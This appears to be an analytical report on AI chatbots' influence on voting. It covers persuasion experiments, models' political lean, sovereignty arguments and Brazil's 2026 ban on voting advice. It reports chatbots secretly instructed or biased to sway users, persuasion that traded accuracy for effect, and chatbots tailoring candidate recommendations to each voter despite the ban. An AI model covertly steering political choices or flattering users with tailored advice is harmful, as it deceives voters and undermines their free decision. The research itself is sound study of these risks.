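A short conversation with a chatbot can change how people say they will vote, but most of the evidence for this comes from chatbots that researchers had told to be persuasive. When a voter asks ChatGPT about the parties, its answers may favor one side, but it hasn't been told to campaign for anyone. The few experiments with chatbots that favored one side without being told to persuade found small effects or none.

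### Chatbots told to persuade

*Nature* and *Science* each published a large set of persuasion experiments in December 2025. In *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants said how they expected to vote, chatted with a model that supported one of the leading candidates, and then answered again. The researchers had told the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the person's views. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American sample had 2,306 people, and participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

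*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that supported her. A move that small doesn't necessarily change a vote, since someone who goes from 10 to 14 still prefers Trump. The effect in Canada was larger, at about 10 points. Lin writes that one in 11 voters switched to Mark Carney after talking to the chatbot that supported him, and one in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after talking to the one that supported Poilievre. The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans had already spent years forming opinions of Trump.

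The chatbots did more to win over opponents than to strengthen existing support. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with GPT-4 and 1,968 people, had a similar result.

The chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Some of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong, and chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The Spokesman-Review notes that the researchers checked the claims with an AI tool, which could itself be politically biased.

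*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, examined opinions on policy rather than votes, and what makes a model more persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue for set positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved their ratings by 11.8 points.

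| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to provide information, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
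| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. A company in California can apparently make a chatbot much more persuasive through a routine update, and voters abroad would have no way of knowing it had changed.

Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The share of accurate claims from GPT-4o fell from about 80% to 60% when it was told to rely on facts instead of tactics such as storytelling, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

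Other experiments suggest that chatbots have less of an advantage over other forms of persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a Claude chatbot with a video of a human advocate. Both argued for immigration, and the views of the 5,198 participants shifted about as much with either.

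Newer models have since proved more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The models still moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They seem to have done so by writing more, with replies averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both about equally persuasive.

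### How long the change lasts, and whether people act on it

About 30% of the American effect in the *Nature* study lasted more than a month. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election. But if people ask chatbots only days before voting, as De León and colleagues expect, they will vote before most of the effect has faded.

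Ballots are secret, so these experiments rely on what people say they would do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour instead, and found that models could get UK adults to sign real petitions or donate money. But a model's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do, and conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to act. A 10-point shift in stated preference may therefore produce a much smaller shift in votes.

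### Chatbots that only lean

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested whether chatbots sway voters without being told to. While Joe Biden was still running in 2024, they had 695 registered American voters discuss his and Donald Trump's policies with GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3. Another 240 people wrote down their own thoughts instead. All three models consistently favoured Biden. After five exchanges, the people who had used a chatbot had moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further towards Biden than those who hadn't.

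It isn't clear that the models' pro-Biden lean caused this effect. Overall, the most pro-Biden of the three models, Llama 3, had the smallest effect and the least pro-Biden, GPT-4, had the largest, though the differences were slight. Among undecided voters, the order of the effects was reversed, as one would expect if the lean mattered. The comparison group learned nothing new about the candidates, so a balanced discussion might also have moved people.

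Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) designed a better test in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They picked models that took especially liberal or conservative positions on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes. Each of 1,523 Americans supported or opposed one proposal on each subject, usually after a three-minute chat with a model. In some chats, the researchers had secretly told the model to argue for its position. In others, they had told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

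The secret instruction made the models more persuasive by 10.6 percentage points. Without it, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study could still have missed a small effect of up to about 1.4 points, based on a rough conversion of its margin of error, which is reported as odds.

One possible reason for the null result is that the models' leanings hardly showed. Chats with uninstructed models ended on the model's side only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for instructed ones. A model that picks the liberal answer in a questionnaire may still describe both sides fairly when someone asks about gun control. The models in Potter and colleagues' study discussed two named candidates and clearly treated them differently, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

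In a Yale experiment, reading chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted participants' political opinions, even though nobody had designed the summaries to change minds, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the shift as subtle and notes that it occurred even when the summaries were accurate.

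Other researchers deliberately gave a chatbot a hidden political lean, which is closer to what an owner or government might do. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. In one task, participants divided a city's spare money between four services. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats gave veterans 5.5 percentage points more of the budget and education 5.7 points less. In another, participants formed an opinion on an obscure subject such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81% of the time, they began by asking what the subject was, much as a voter might ask about an unfamiliar party.

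A chatbot can have a hidden lean without making false claims or openly supporting a party. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed only the values a chatbot used to frame the same content, and this changed their 336 participants' choices about American defence spending.

Noticing a model's bias doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, those who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. A warning may work better, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive after people read that it was biased against their party.

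### Why elections may be harder to move than opinions

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. It finds that older influences, such as politicians' own lies, mattered far more than AI in the 2024 elections, despite many commentators' predictions that AI would disrupt them. Most voters have long-standing party loyalties, and many pay little attention to political messages of any kind.

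People who doubt that chatbots change votes draw their best evidence from ordinary campaigning. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. The same reviewers ran nine new experiments and again found an average effect of zero. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

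Unlike someone who sees an advert, a voter who asks a chatbot for advice wants an answer, may be undecided, and can raise objections and get a reply. She may also trust the chatbot more than an advert because no party paid for it. Undecided voters moved more than committed ones in Potter and colleagues' experiment, where 24% of them shifted to Biden. Simon and Altay's paper also predates the *Nature* and *Science* studies by five months, and much of it is about fake content and targeted adverts rather than voters' own questions.

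The participants in these experiments had not sought voting advice. Researchers paid them to discuss assigned subjects. People who do seek advice might be easier to persuade because they are undecided, or harder because they also read newspapers and use voting advice applications. If they ask shortly before an election, the effect has less time to fade, but Potter and colleagues cite earlier research in which persuasion worked less well close to election day.

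### How many votes a lean could move

A rough calculation can show when a lean would be large enough to change a result. Suppose a million people vote for either a Blue party or a Green party, and Green would win by 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 votes. Then:

votes off Green's lead = 2 × voters × share who ask × share who get advice slanted towards Blue × share of those who switch

The 2 is there because each switcher takes one vote from Green and gives one to Blue.

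Suppose 5% of voters ask a chatbot whom to support, close to the 4.5% in the British survey. Suppose also that half of them get advice slanted towards Blue, which is a guess, and that 2% of that half switch from Green to Blue. A switch of about 2% would produce the 3.9-point growth in Biden's lead in Potter and colleagues' sample. So 50,000 people ask, 25,000 get slanted advice and 500 switch. Green's lead falls by 1,000 votes, and Green still wins by 4,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

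| Assumption changed | Share who ask | Share who get slanted advice | Share who switch | Votes off Green's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 2% | 1,000 |
| Fewer people ask | 3% | 50% | 2% | 600 |
| More people ask | 15% | 50% | 2% | 3,000 |
| Slanted advice is rare | 5% | 10% | 2% | 200 |
| All the advice is slanted | 5% | 100% | 2% | 2,000 |
| The lean has no effect | 5% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
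| The chatbots are as persuasive as those in Canada | 5% | 50% | 10% | 5,000 |

Doubling any of the three shares doubles the result. The share who switch matters most because the evidence on it varies so much, from no effect in Aldahoul and colleagues' uninstructed chats to nearly 10% in Canada. It is the only share that can erase Green's lead by itself, although changes to the other two could do so together. If 15% of voters asked and all of them got advice slanted towards Blue, 2% switching would cut the lead by 6,000 votes and Blue would win.

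The starting figure of 1,000 would fall to 400 if everyone asked a month before the vote and 40% of the effect survived. But the calculation leaves out people who see AI summaries in search results without asking for advice. Those summaries may also influence people, since a 200-word message from a model trying to persuade people moved them by 6 to 7 points in the *Science* study.

Deliberate tampering would be much more dangerous than an unintended lean. Suppose three-quarters of the people who ask a chatbot use the same one, roughly ChatGPT's position in Britain, and its owner secretly tells it to argue for Blue. If 10% of those users switched to Blue, Green's lead would fall by 7,500 votes, enough to lose it the election, even though only 5% of voters had asked a chatbot. The American results suggest that 10% may be too high for famous candidates. At 4%, the lead would fall by 3,000 votes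 and Green would still win.

### Leans that add up and leans that cancel out

Slants in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose the 50,000 people who ask are split 50%, 30% and 20% between three chatbots, and each chatbot gets 2% of its users to switch to the party it favours. If all three favour Blue, Green's lead falls by 2,000 votes. If the least used favours Green instead, the lead falls by 1,200. If the most used favours Blue and the other two favour Green, the lead doesn't change, although 1,000 people have switched. A mild slant that the popular chatbots share can therefore change the lead more than a strong slant in one that few people use.

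On American politics, models seem to share a liberal lean. Potter and colleagues had 18 models choose between Biden and Trump 100 times each. Sixteen chose Biden every time, including models from China's Alibaba and France's Mistral, and the other two did so in most trials. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had typed into ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. A panel of other models judged most answers neutral, but rated more of each model's answers liberal than conservative. The gap was 7.1 percentage points for Grok, 12.5 for DeepSeek, 14.8 for Claude, 18.0 for Alibaba's Qwen and 23.5 for Mistral. As in Barmettler's Swiss test, switching to a supplier in another country would do little to offset the lean.

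Results from other countries are more mixed. In Hungary, Grok and Copilot made mistakes that helped opposite sides, so some of their effects would cancel out. In the Netherlands, the two parties that chatbots favoured most were on the left and the right, which would limit the effect on the overall balance between the two sides. But the smaller parties that the chatbots overlooked would lose votes to both, and in a proportional system a few thousand votes can decide whether a small party wins a seat.

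## Arguments from sovereignty, and the replies

A small Dutch party could lose a seat because of a slanted chatbot, whether the developer was in San Francisco or Rotterdam. People who think the foreign case is worse, or that a state is entitled to do more about it, usually appeal to sovereignty. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that compares AI with oil, finds "a kaleidoscope of meanings" in use. In debates about elections, the word covers at least four arguments: against outsiders shaping a people's choice, against a power over voters that nobody may ever have used, against companies that answer to no one in the country, and against a few firms in two countries setting the defaults for everyone else.

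### Self-government

The argument from self-government goes like this:

1. A people has the right to settle its own political future, mainly through elections.
2. Outsiders have no right to a share in that decision.
3. A foreign company whose chatbot changes how people vote takes such a share.
4. The state may therefore act to prevent it.

The right to self-determination has a firm legal basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, says that all peoples "freely determine their political status" (quoted in *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty*, 2025). Ohlin (2020), in *The Promise of Self-Determination*, argues that lawyers have long ignored this right and that it captures the wrong of election interference better than the rule against intervention does. It also seems to suit chatbots better, since it doesn't obviously require coercion. Philipp Rothkirch,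 in Völkerrechtsblog's *Foreign Election Interference* (2022), made a similar case against foreign states' disinformation campaigns. But the law is still unclear on low-intensity operations of that kind, as a response on the same blog, *Tackling Foreign Election Interference Through Self-Determination* (2023), noted, and a chatbot's unintended lean is milder still.

Philosophers disagree about whether outsiders have no right to a say in a country's elections. In 2021 Steven Schuurman, a rich Dutch entrepreneur who was worried about climate change, gave €1.25 million to Germany's Green Party and €1.35 million to two Dutch parties. Bengtson and Timmer (2026), in *Politics and Foreign Donations*, conclude that the German donation involved no wrong that the Dutch ones did not. Schuurman had no vote in Germany, but they think the question is who *should* have a say. Women who tried to influence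 elections before they could vote did nothing wrong. On one popular view, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and German climate policy affects the Dutch. On another, everyone subject to a country's laws should have a say, which includes foreigners who do business there.

A defender of borders can reply that a domestic donor gets more say than he should, while a foreign donor should have no say at all. Bengtson and Timmer answer that both have too much influence. They add that someone from Copenhagen who donates to a party in Aarhus's municipal election has no vote there either, and they see no relevant difference between that donation and one from abroad. This comparison is less convincing than the rest of their case, because people in both cities elect the same national parliament, which can regulate such donations on behalf of both.

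The self-government argument is harder to apply when the outsider is a company. No company has a vote anywhere, so a Dutch AI firm that swayed a Dutch election would also be taking a share of influence it had no right to. Its owners might be Dutch voters, but they might equally be Canadian pension funds. The argument applies more clearly to foreign states, because if the US government ordered OpenAI to favour a Dutch party, one people's government would be helping to choose another's. Bengtson and Timmer set foreign states aside, partly because a state presumably can't donate to its own elections, which leaves no domestic case to compare.

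Even then, the right has limits. Fabre (2018), in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion*, argues that a state may sometimes subvert another country's election to prevent mass violations of human rights, because voters have no right to authorise them. One example is Serbia in 2000, where foreign governments helped the opponents of Slobodan Milošević. MacIntosh, in *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities*, goes further, arguing that countries meddle in American elections because the results affect them and they have no formal voice, and that the United States should therefore give them one, perhaps by making its media carry some foreign journalism.

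Neither argument does much to excuse a chatbot's unintended lean. ChatGPT's errors about Dutch parties neither prevent atrocities nor express the interests of Americans whom Dutch policy affects. But Fabre's account does help locate the harm, because it separates interference with people's freedom to vote, with the contest between candidates, and with the count. A slanted chatbot makes the contest less fair without interfering with the count or people's freedom to vote.

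### Foreign newspapers and the right to information

The UN treaty that protects self-determination also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". The European Convention on Human Rights uses the same phrase. This right belongs to readers as well as publishers, and it directly challenges the idea that a company takes a share in a decision by influencing it. A Dutch voter who changes her mind after reading an American book on immigration has still decided for herself, and countries where foreign books are widely sold can still govern themselves.

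The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Rights and Wrongs of Electoral Interference* that when foreign interference in an election is wrong, the reason is generally not that it is foreign. He accepts that Russia's interference in the 2016 American election was wrong. Outside the Beltway's *Foreign Interference in Elections* calls the argument interesting but says Somin takes it too far.

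The right to information has limits. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states license broadcasters, and it allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security. A government that wanted to block ChatGPT before an election would have to show why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. A label telling voters who built a chatbot would be much easier to justify, since they could still use it.

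A chatbot also differs from a newspaper in ways that weaken the comparison. A candidate can read and answer a newspaper's attack, but a chatbot answers each voter privately, in a neutral tone, and the candidate never sees what it said. These differences are good reasons to worry more about a slanted chatbot than a slanted newspaper, but they apply to a Dutch chatbot as much as to a foreign one.

MacIntosh doubts that hiding the author of a political message is always bad. Suppose Vladimir Putin had an excellent argument for cooperation between Russia and the United States. Americans might dismiss it if he signed it, so an anonymous advert could help them judge it on its merits. Signed adverts can also win people over through repetition alone. But hiding the author helps voters only when the argument is good, and they can't rely on that. A chatbot may also give voters no argument to judge.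 When ChatGPT left the Tisza Party out of its advice to Hungarians, voters who didn't notice the omission could hardly evaluate it.

### Dependence on a power that nobody has used

Erikson's warning concerned something the US government could do. Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, explains why that possibility alone might be grounds for complaint. Republicans in this sense hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. Philosophers call this condition domination, and the standard example is a slave with a kind master.

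Pettit (2016), in *The globalized republican ideal*, extends the idea to whole peoples, arguing that neither other states nor multinational corporations should dominate them. As *The Domination of States* (2016) explains, Pettit starts from the observation that whoever dominates a state also dominates its citizens. Applied to chatbots, the argument has four steps:

1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in their choices at will.
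2. Changing what voters learn about parties and candidates is a way of interfering in their choices.
3. Foreign developers, and the governments that can give them orders, are able to do this without the voters' consent.
4. Voters who depend on those developers are therefore less free already, whatever the developers intend.

The sovereignty argument relies only on the fact that OpenAI could change ChatGPT's answers overnight, so it doesn't require proof that any model is biased or that any vote has changed. *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank FEPS, makes a similar point about technology in general. It argues that control over chips, cloud computing and algorithms now determines geopolitical influence, and that states increasingly use other countries' dependence as a weapon.

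One difficulty is that the argument covers too much. The Dutch also depend on foreign companies for their phones, their operating systems and much of their cloud computing. *Sovereign AI* (2025) accepts that no state can escape every dependency and that each must choose which to live with. Someone who wants independence in election advice therefore has to explain why it should come before, say, independence in cloud computing. The case for that priority isn't obvious yet, with perhaps one voter in twenty using AI to choose a party.

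Another difficulty is that voters, unlike slaves, can leave. A Dutch voter who distrusts ChatGPT can open StemWijzer, a newspaper or another chatbot. How much a choice of chatbots protects her depends on the danger. If one owner secretly retuned a chatbot to favour a party, a voter who compared it with a competitor's might notice. If the US government gave all American developers the same order, switching from ChatGPT to Gemini wouldn't help, and she would have to try France's Mistral or a Chinese service.

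Being able to choose among models helps least when they all share the same political lean. Barmettler found much the same tilt in models from five countries and concluded that "market diversity does not produce political diversity".

A political lean shared by several models isn't clearly domination in Pettit's sense, which requires someone able to interfere at will. If the models picked up the lean from the same web text, nobody is using it to control anyone. Critics of Pettit see this as a general weakness in his theory, because social structures can oppress people without an identifiable person responsible. In the case of elections, the dependence argument covers a secret American order, which nobody has shown to exist, but hardly applies to the shared lean that researchers have measured.

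### Accountability

A republican can accept a great deal of power as long as the people under it have some control over it. Parliament can raise Dutch taxes without dominating Dutch taxpayers, since they can vote its members out. By the same reasoning, anyone with great influence over what voters hear should answer to those voters, or to the courts and parliaments that act for them. Dutch voters can't remove OpenAI's managers or the American politicians who regulate the company. So on this view, OpenAI has an influence over Dutch elections that it has no authority to exercise.

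Roberts (2024) argues in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* that digital sovereignty should mean legitimate control of technology, not just control. Big technology companies have plenty of control, but the people affected get little say in the companies' decisions, and it is questionable whether the results serve those people well. Roberts therefore calls the companies "quasi-sovereigns". Nils Reimann's book *Foreign Electoral Interference* likewise counts a lack of accountability among the problems that some kinds of interference cause.

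But foreign companies can still be held accountable. SDG Action's *Digital sovereignty can further human rights* points out that the European Court of Justice invalidated transfers of Europeans' data to the United States because of American surveillance. EU laws on privacy and online services also apply to American firms. Bengtson and Timmer make the same reply about foreign donors. European consumers punished Elon Musk for working with Donald Trump by not buying Teslas, and a court can act against the party that received a foreign donation even if it has no power over the donor. They conclude that foreign and domestic donors differ in accountability only "in degree and not in kind".

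Bengtson and Timmer's point about the recipient doesn't carry over to chatbots. The party that gains from a chatbot's political lean may have played no part in it and may not know about it, so there is nobody in the country to punish unless a local firm operates the chatbot. A difference in degree can also be enough for a lawmaker. Bengtson and Timmer want to know whether foreign donations are wrong in a special way, whereas a regulator wants to know which companies will hand over their system prompts. Moldovan voters have a stronger complaint than Dutch voters because Moldova, unlike the EU, can't threaten a company with the loss of a huge market.

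A domestic developer isn't automatically accountable either. Dutch voters can't dismiss the owner of a Dutch AI company, and *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, a complaint that applies wherever the provider is based. The practical advantage of a domestic company is that the Dutch authorities can search its offices and question its engineers, but this helps only if someone has the job of doing it. Erikson proposes independent audits of chatbots' voting advice but notes that Canada has no politically independent agency suited to overseeing them. A Canadian chatbot could therefore escape scrutiny there about as easily as an American one.

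### Inequality

The argument from inequality is about who sets a model's defaults, meaning the assumptions it makes when the user doesn't specify any. It is mostly the work of people who write about minority cultures. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that generative AI turns the majority's way of understanding the world into the starting point for everyone. Much the same reasoning applies to small countries:

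1. A few firms, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the models that most of the world uses.
2. These models' defaults come from the cultures that dominate the web and from the firms' own judgement.
3. Other communities can neither build a comparable model nor pick out the parts they want.
4. They therefore have to discuss their own politics on terms that other people have set.

In reply to those who compare models with foreign books, Abiri and Towfigh argue that a minority school can choose which books go in its library but can't remove the assumptions it dislikes from a model. They add that the school can't train a replacement, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes more text than exists in most small languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes a related fear, that reliance on American or Chinese models will let outsiders "dictate local reality".

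Abiri and Towfigh also cite *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, a European Court of Human Rights case about television. The court held that formal access to channels is not enough for democracy, and that programmes overall should reflect "the variety of opinions encountered in the society". If courts applied this to chatbots, a government might have a duty to ensure some variety in the political guidance its citizens get. That duty would call for a very different policy from keeping foreign models out, and such models could even help to fulfil it.

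The argument is weakest in claiming that nobody can correct the defaults afterwards. Abiri and Towfigh say that post-training changes a model's output but not its knowledge. But voters read only the output, so that is what matters for elections. Post-training and system prompts have both shifted Chinese models' answers about China. A Dutch operator could correct many defaults in the same way if it knew which ones were wrong.

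It is also unclear whether a national model would have different defaults. Barmettler takes the similarity between Chinese and Western models as evidence that pre-training text does not cause their lean. But the developers train on much of the same web, so their models should give similar answers if the text does cause it. In that case, a Dutch model trained on the same archives would probably share the lean.

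Speakers of small languages have a more concrete grievance, because a model can give them quite different advice from what it gives other voters. When Barmettler put Swiss referendum questions to Mistral's model, it answered yes to 17% of them in German and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The Romansh figure is shaky because the model refused to answer 42% of those questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 98% of the time, so in this test the American model was more consistent than the European one.

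Inequality exists inside countries too. Abiri and Towfigh quote the philosopher Will Kymlicka's remark that the state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities". A national model built around standard Dutch could leave Frisian speakers with the same complaint that Dutch speakers have now.

### When a government sets the defaults

The arguments from dependence and inequality both seem to support building national models, often called "sovereign AI". But a government that pays for a model may want a say in its answers, and it has more reason than most foreign companies to care who wins elections. In a Dutch municipal election, for example, the parties in power always have a preference, while OpenAI probably has none.

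*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment (the methods developers use to control a model's behaviour), warns that these methods can quietly turn models into "normative gatekeepers". Colville and colleagues think demand for sovereign AI and growing reliance on chatbots together create the conditions for tighter state control of information. They mention local versions of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of those rights.

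Democracies are tempted too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes South Korean efforts to build models that reflect "national historical truths rather than imported equivocations". Koreans may have good reason to resent a foreign chatbot that hedges about their history. But a ministry that can decide which historical truths a model tells might also try to influence what the model says about the ministry's own record.

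*Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* treats state sovereignty as a means by which a people can determine its own future, and argues that absolute sovereignty would destroy the self-determination it is supposed to protect. If that is right, a government can't use its people's right to self-government to justify controlling what they read before they vote. *Sovereign AI* similarly asks whose values a national model contains and what democratic legitimacy those values have.

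The danger is greatest in countries with the least press freedom. A foreign chatbot may be one of the few places where people there can read about the opposition, even if, as Waight and colleagues found, its answers in the local language tend to be more favorable to the government. In the Netherlands, journalists and courts would have a good chance of exposing a ministry that interfered with a public model, much as they would if it interfered with a public broadcaster.

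### Allies, rivals and domestic firms

Two comparisons show how much each argument depends on nationality. Both involve a pair of chatbots with the same political lean and the same number of Dutch users. The first pair is American and Chinese, and the second is American and Dutch.

| Argument | Is the Chinese chatbot worse than the American one? | Is the American chatbot worse than the Dutch one? |
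|---|---|---|
| Self-government | No, since Americans have no more right than Chinese people to a share in Dutch elections | Yes, if outsiders have no right to a share |
| Dependence | Only if American law limits the developer's power better | Only if Dutch institutions keep the Dutch firm in check |
| Accountability | Probably, because European authorities can reach American firms more easily | Somewhat, for the same practical reason |
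| Inequality | No, since both come from one of the two dominant countries | Yes between countries, but not for minorities within the Netherlands |

Of the four arguments, only the one from self-government depends entirely on nationality, and Bengtson and Timmer's objections make it hard to defend when the provider is a private company. The arguments from dependence and accountability concern unchecked power. Both would also apply to a Dutch chatbot with three-quarters of the market, a secret system prompt and no auditor, so they support rules for any dominant provider. The argument from inequality depends partly on nationality, because a Dutch model would end one kind of inequality, but only if its defaults differed from the American ones.

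Many governments worry much more about Chinese models than American ones. The sovereignty argument gives them little support, because it applies to any foreign power over voters, however benign, and far more Dutch voters use American chatbots. These governments could instead argue that Beijing may be more likely to misuse its power, since it has tighter legal control over its developers and more quarrels with European governments. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it depends on predicting how two governments will behave, and friendly governments can change after an election.

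The forecast also matters less than where the model runs. Unless it contains a hidden trigger, Beijing can't change a Chinese model that a Dutch broadcaster has already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT whenever it likes. By the logic of the dependence argument, the broadcaster may therefore be freer using the Chinese model, even though China is a rival and the United States is an ally.

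## Election rules and government purchasing rules

Laws against foreign interference mostly depend on intent or on a link to a foreign state, so they rarely apply to a chatbot that unintentionally favors one side. Election regulators can cover such chatbots by limiting what chatbots tell voters, whoever built them. Governments can also decide which models their own staff may use, though this affects voters much less.

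### Brazil's ban on voting advice

On 2 March 2026, seven months before Brazil's general election, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously banned chatbots from giving voting advice. The court runs the country's elections and regulates campaigning. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties. The systems also may not express political opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone in the election, even indirectly. The ban applies even when the user asks for advice.

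Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the text, said the aim was to stop algorithms from interfering in how people decide how to vote. He did not mention foreign companies, and the ban applies equally to chatbots made in Brazil and abroad.

The ban does not mention intent either. A chatbot that slightly favours one candidate by accident would not break the British, Australian and American laws on interference, but it would apparently break the Brazilian rule. The rule is so broad that it is also hard to obey. A chatbot that lists the candidates has to name somebody first, and a fair comparison of two health plans may still make one candidate look better. The ban covers AI "or equivalent technology", so it is unclear whether a questionnaire like StemWijzer would be legal in Brazil.

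The court also required large companies to file plans showing how they would comply. The details are in Portaria 463, an order that the TSE (2026) published at the end of July, which applies to services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil. The court can ask smaller services for a simpler plan. A company with a chatbot must describe what stops the chatbot from recommending how to vote, how the company blocks attempts to get round those safeguards, and how often it tests them before and during the campaign. The company can choose its own technical methods, but the court won't accept its statements alone as proof and can order an audit.

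Two exceptions in the order are relevant to foreign models. A company may withhold information that another country's law forbids it to share, though the court's president can reject that reason and publicly record the refusal as partial non-compliance. Platforms for sharing open-source software also don't have to file a plan, which presumably exempts sites like Hugging Face, where developers download Chinese open-weight models. A Brazilian firm that builds a chatbot on one of those models still has to obey the ban.

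### How well the ban worked

The first test after the ban seemed to show that it had backfired. ITS Rio, a technology research institute, asked seven chatbots the same questions in March, before the ban took effect, and again in May. The questions included whom to vote for and which presidential candidate was best on crime, health or the economy. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%, according to ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026).

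| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. It had blocked election questions in March, and Meta replaced its underlying model in April. Excluding Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. The samples were also very small. The May percentages are consistent with eleven answers per chatbot, so one answer could move a score by nine points.

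ITS Rio counted every ranking as a breach, whatever its basis, because the courts had not yet settled what the ban meant. When the researchers asked who the best presidential candidate was, Claude said it would be wrong to recommend anyone and then summarised the polls, starting with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was ahead. On a strict reading of the ban, this answer prioritises Lula, but many voters would call it neutral. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the test, ranked candidates least often in May, so blocking Chinese products would not have improved compliance.

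A test by the campaign group Ekō found clearer breaches. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers posed as three voters with different politics and asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI the same 25 questions. The chatbots mostly recommended a candidate to suit the voter, according to *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper Diário da Região. Grok recommended Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, to the conservative and Lula to the progressive. The editorial's greater concern was factual errors, which a ban on recommendations does little to prevent. Meta AI, for example, wrongly denied that Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted or jailed.

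The court was short of staff and had no direct penalty for companies that broke the rule, except those that sell election advertising, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*. It could bar those companies, Meta and Kwai, from selling such adverts. For the others, prosecutors or political parties would have to bring a case. In July, four civil society groups asked prosecutors to sue over ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The prosecutors opened an inquiry and asked the companies behind those four chatbots, as well as Anthropic and Perplexity, to respond to the test results.

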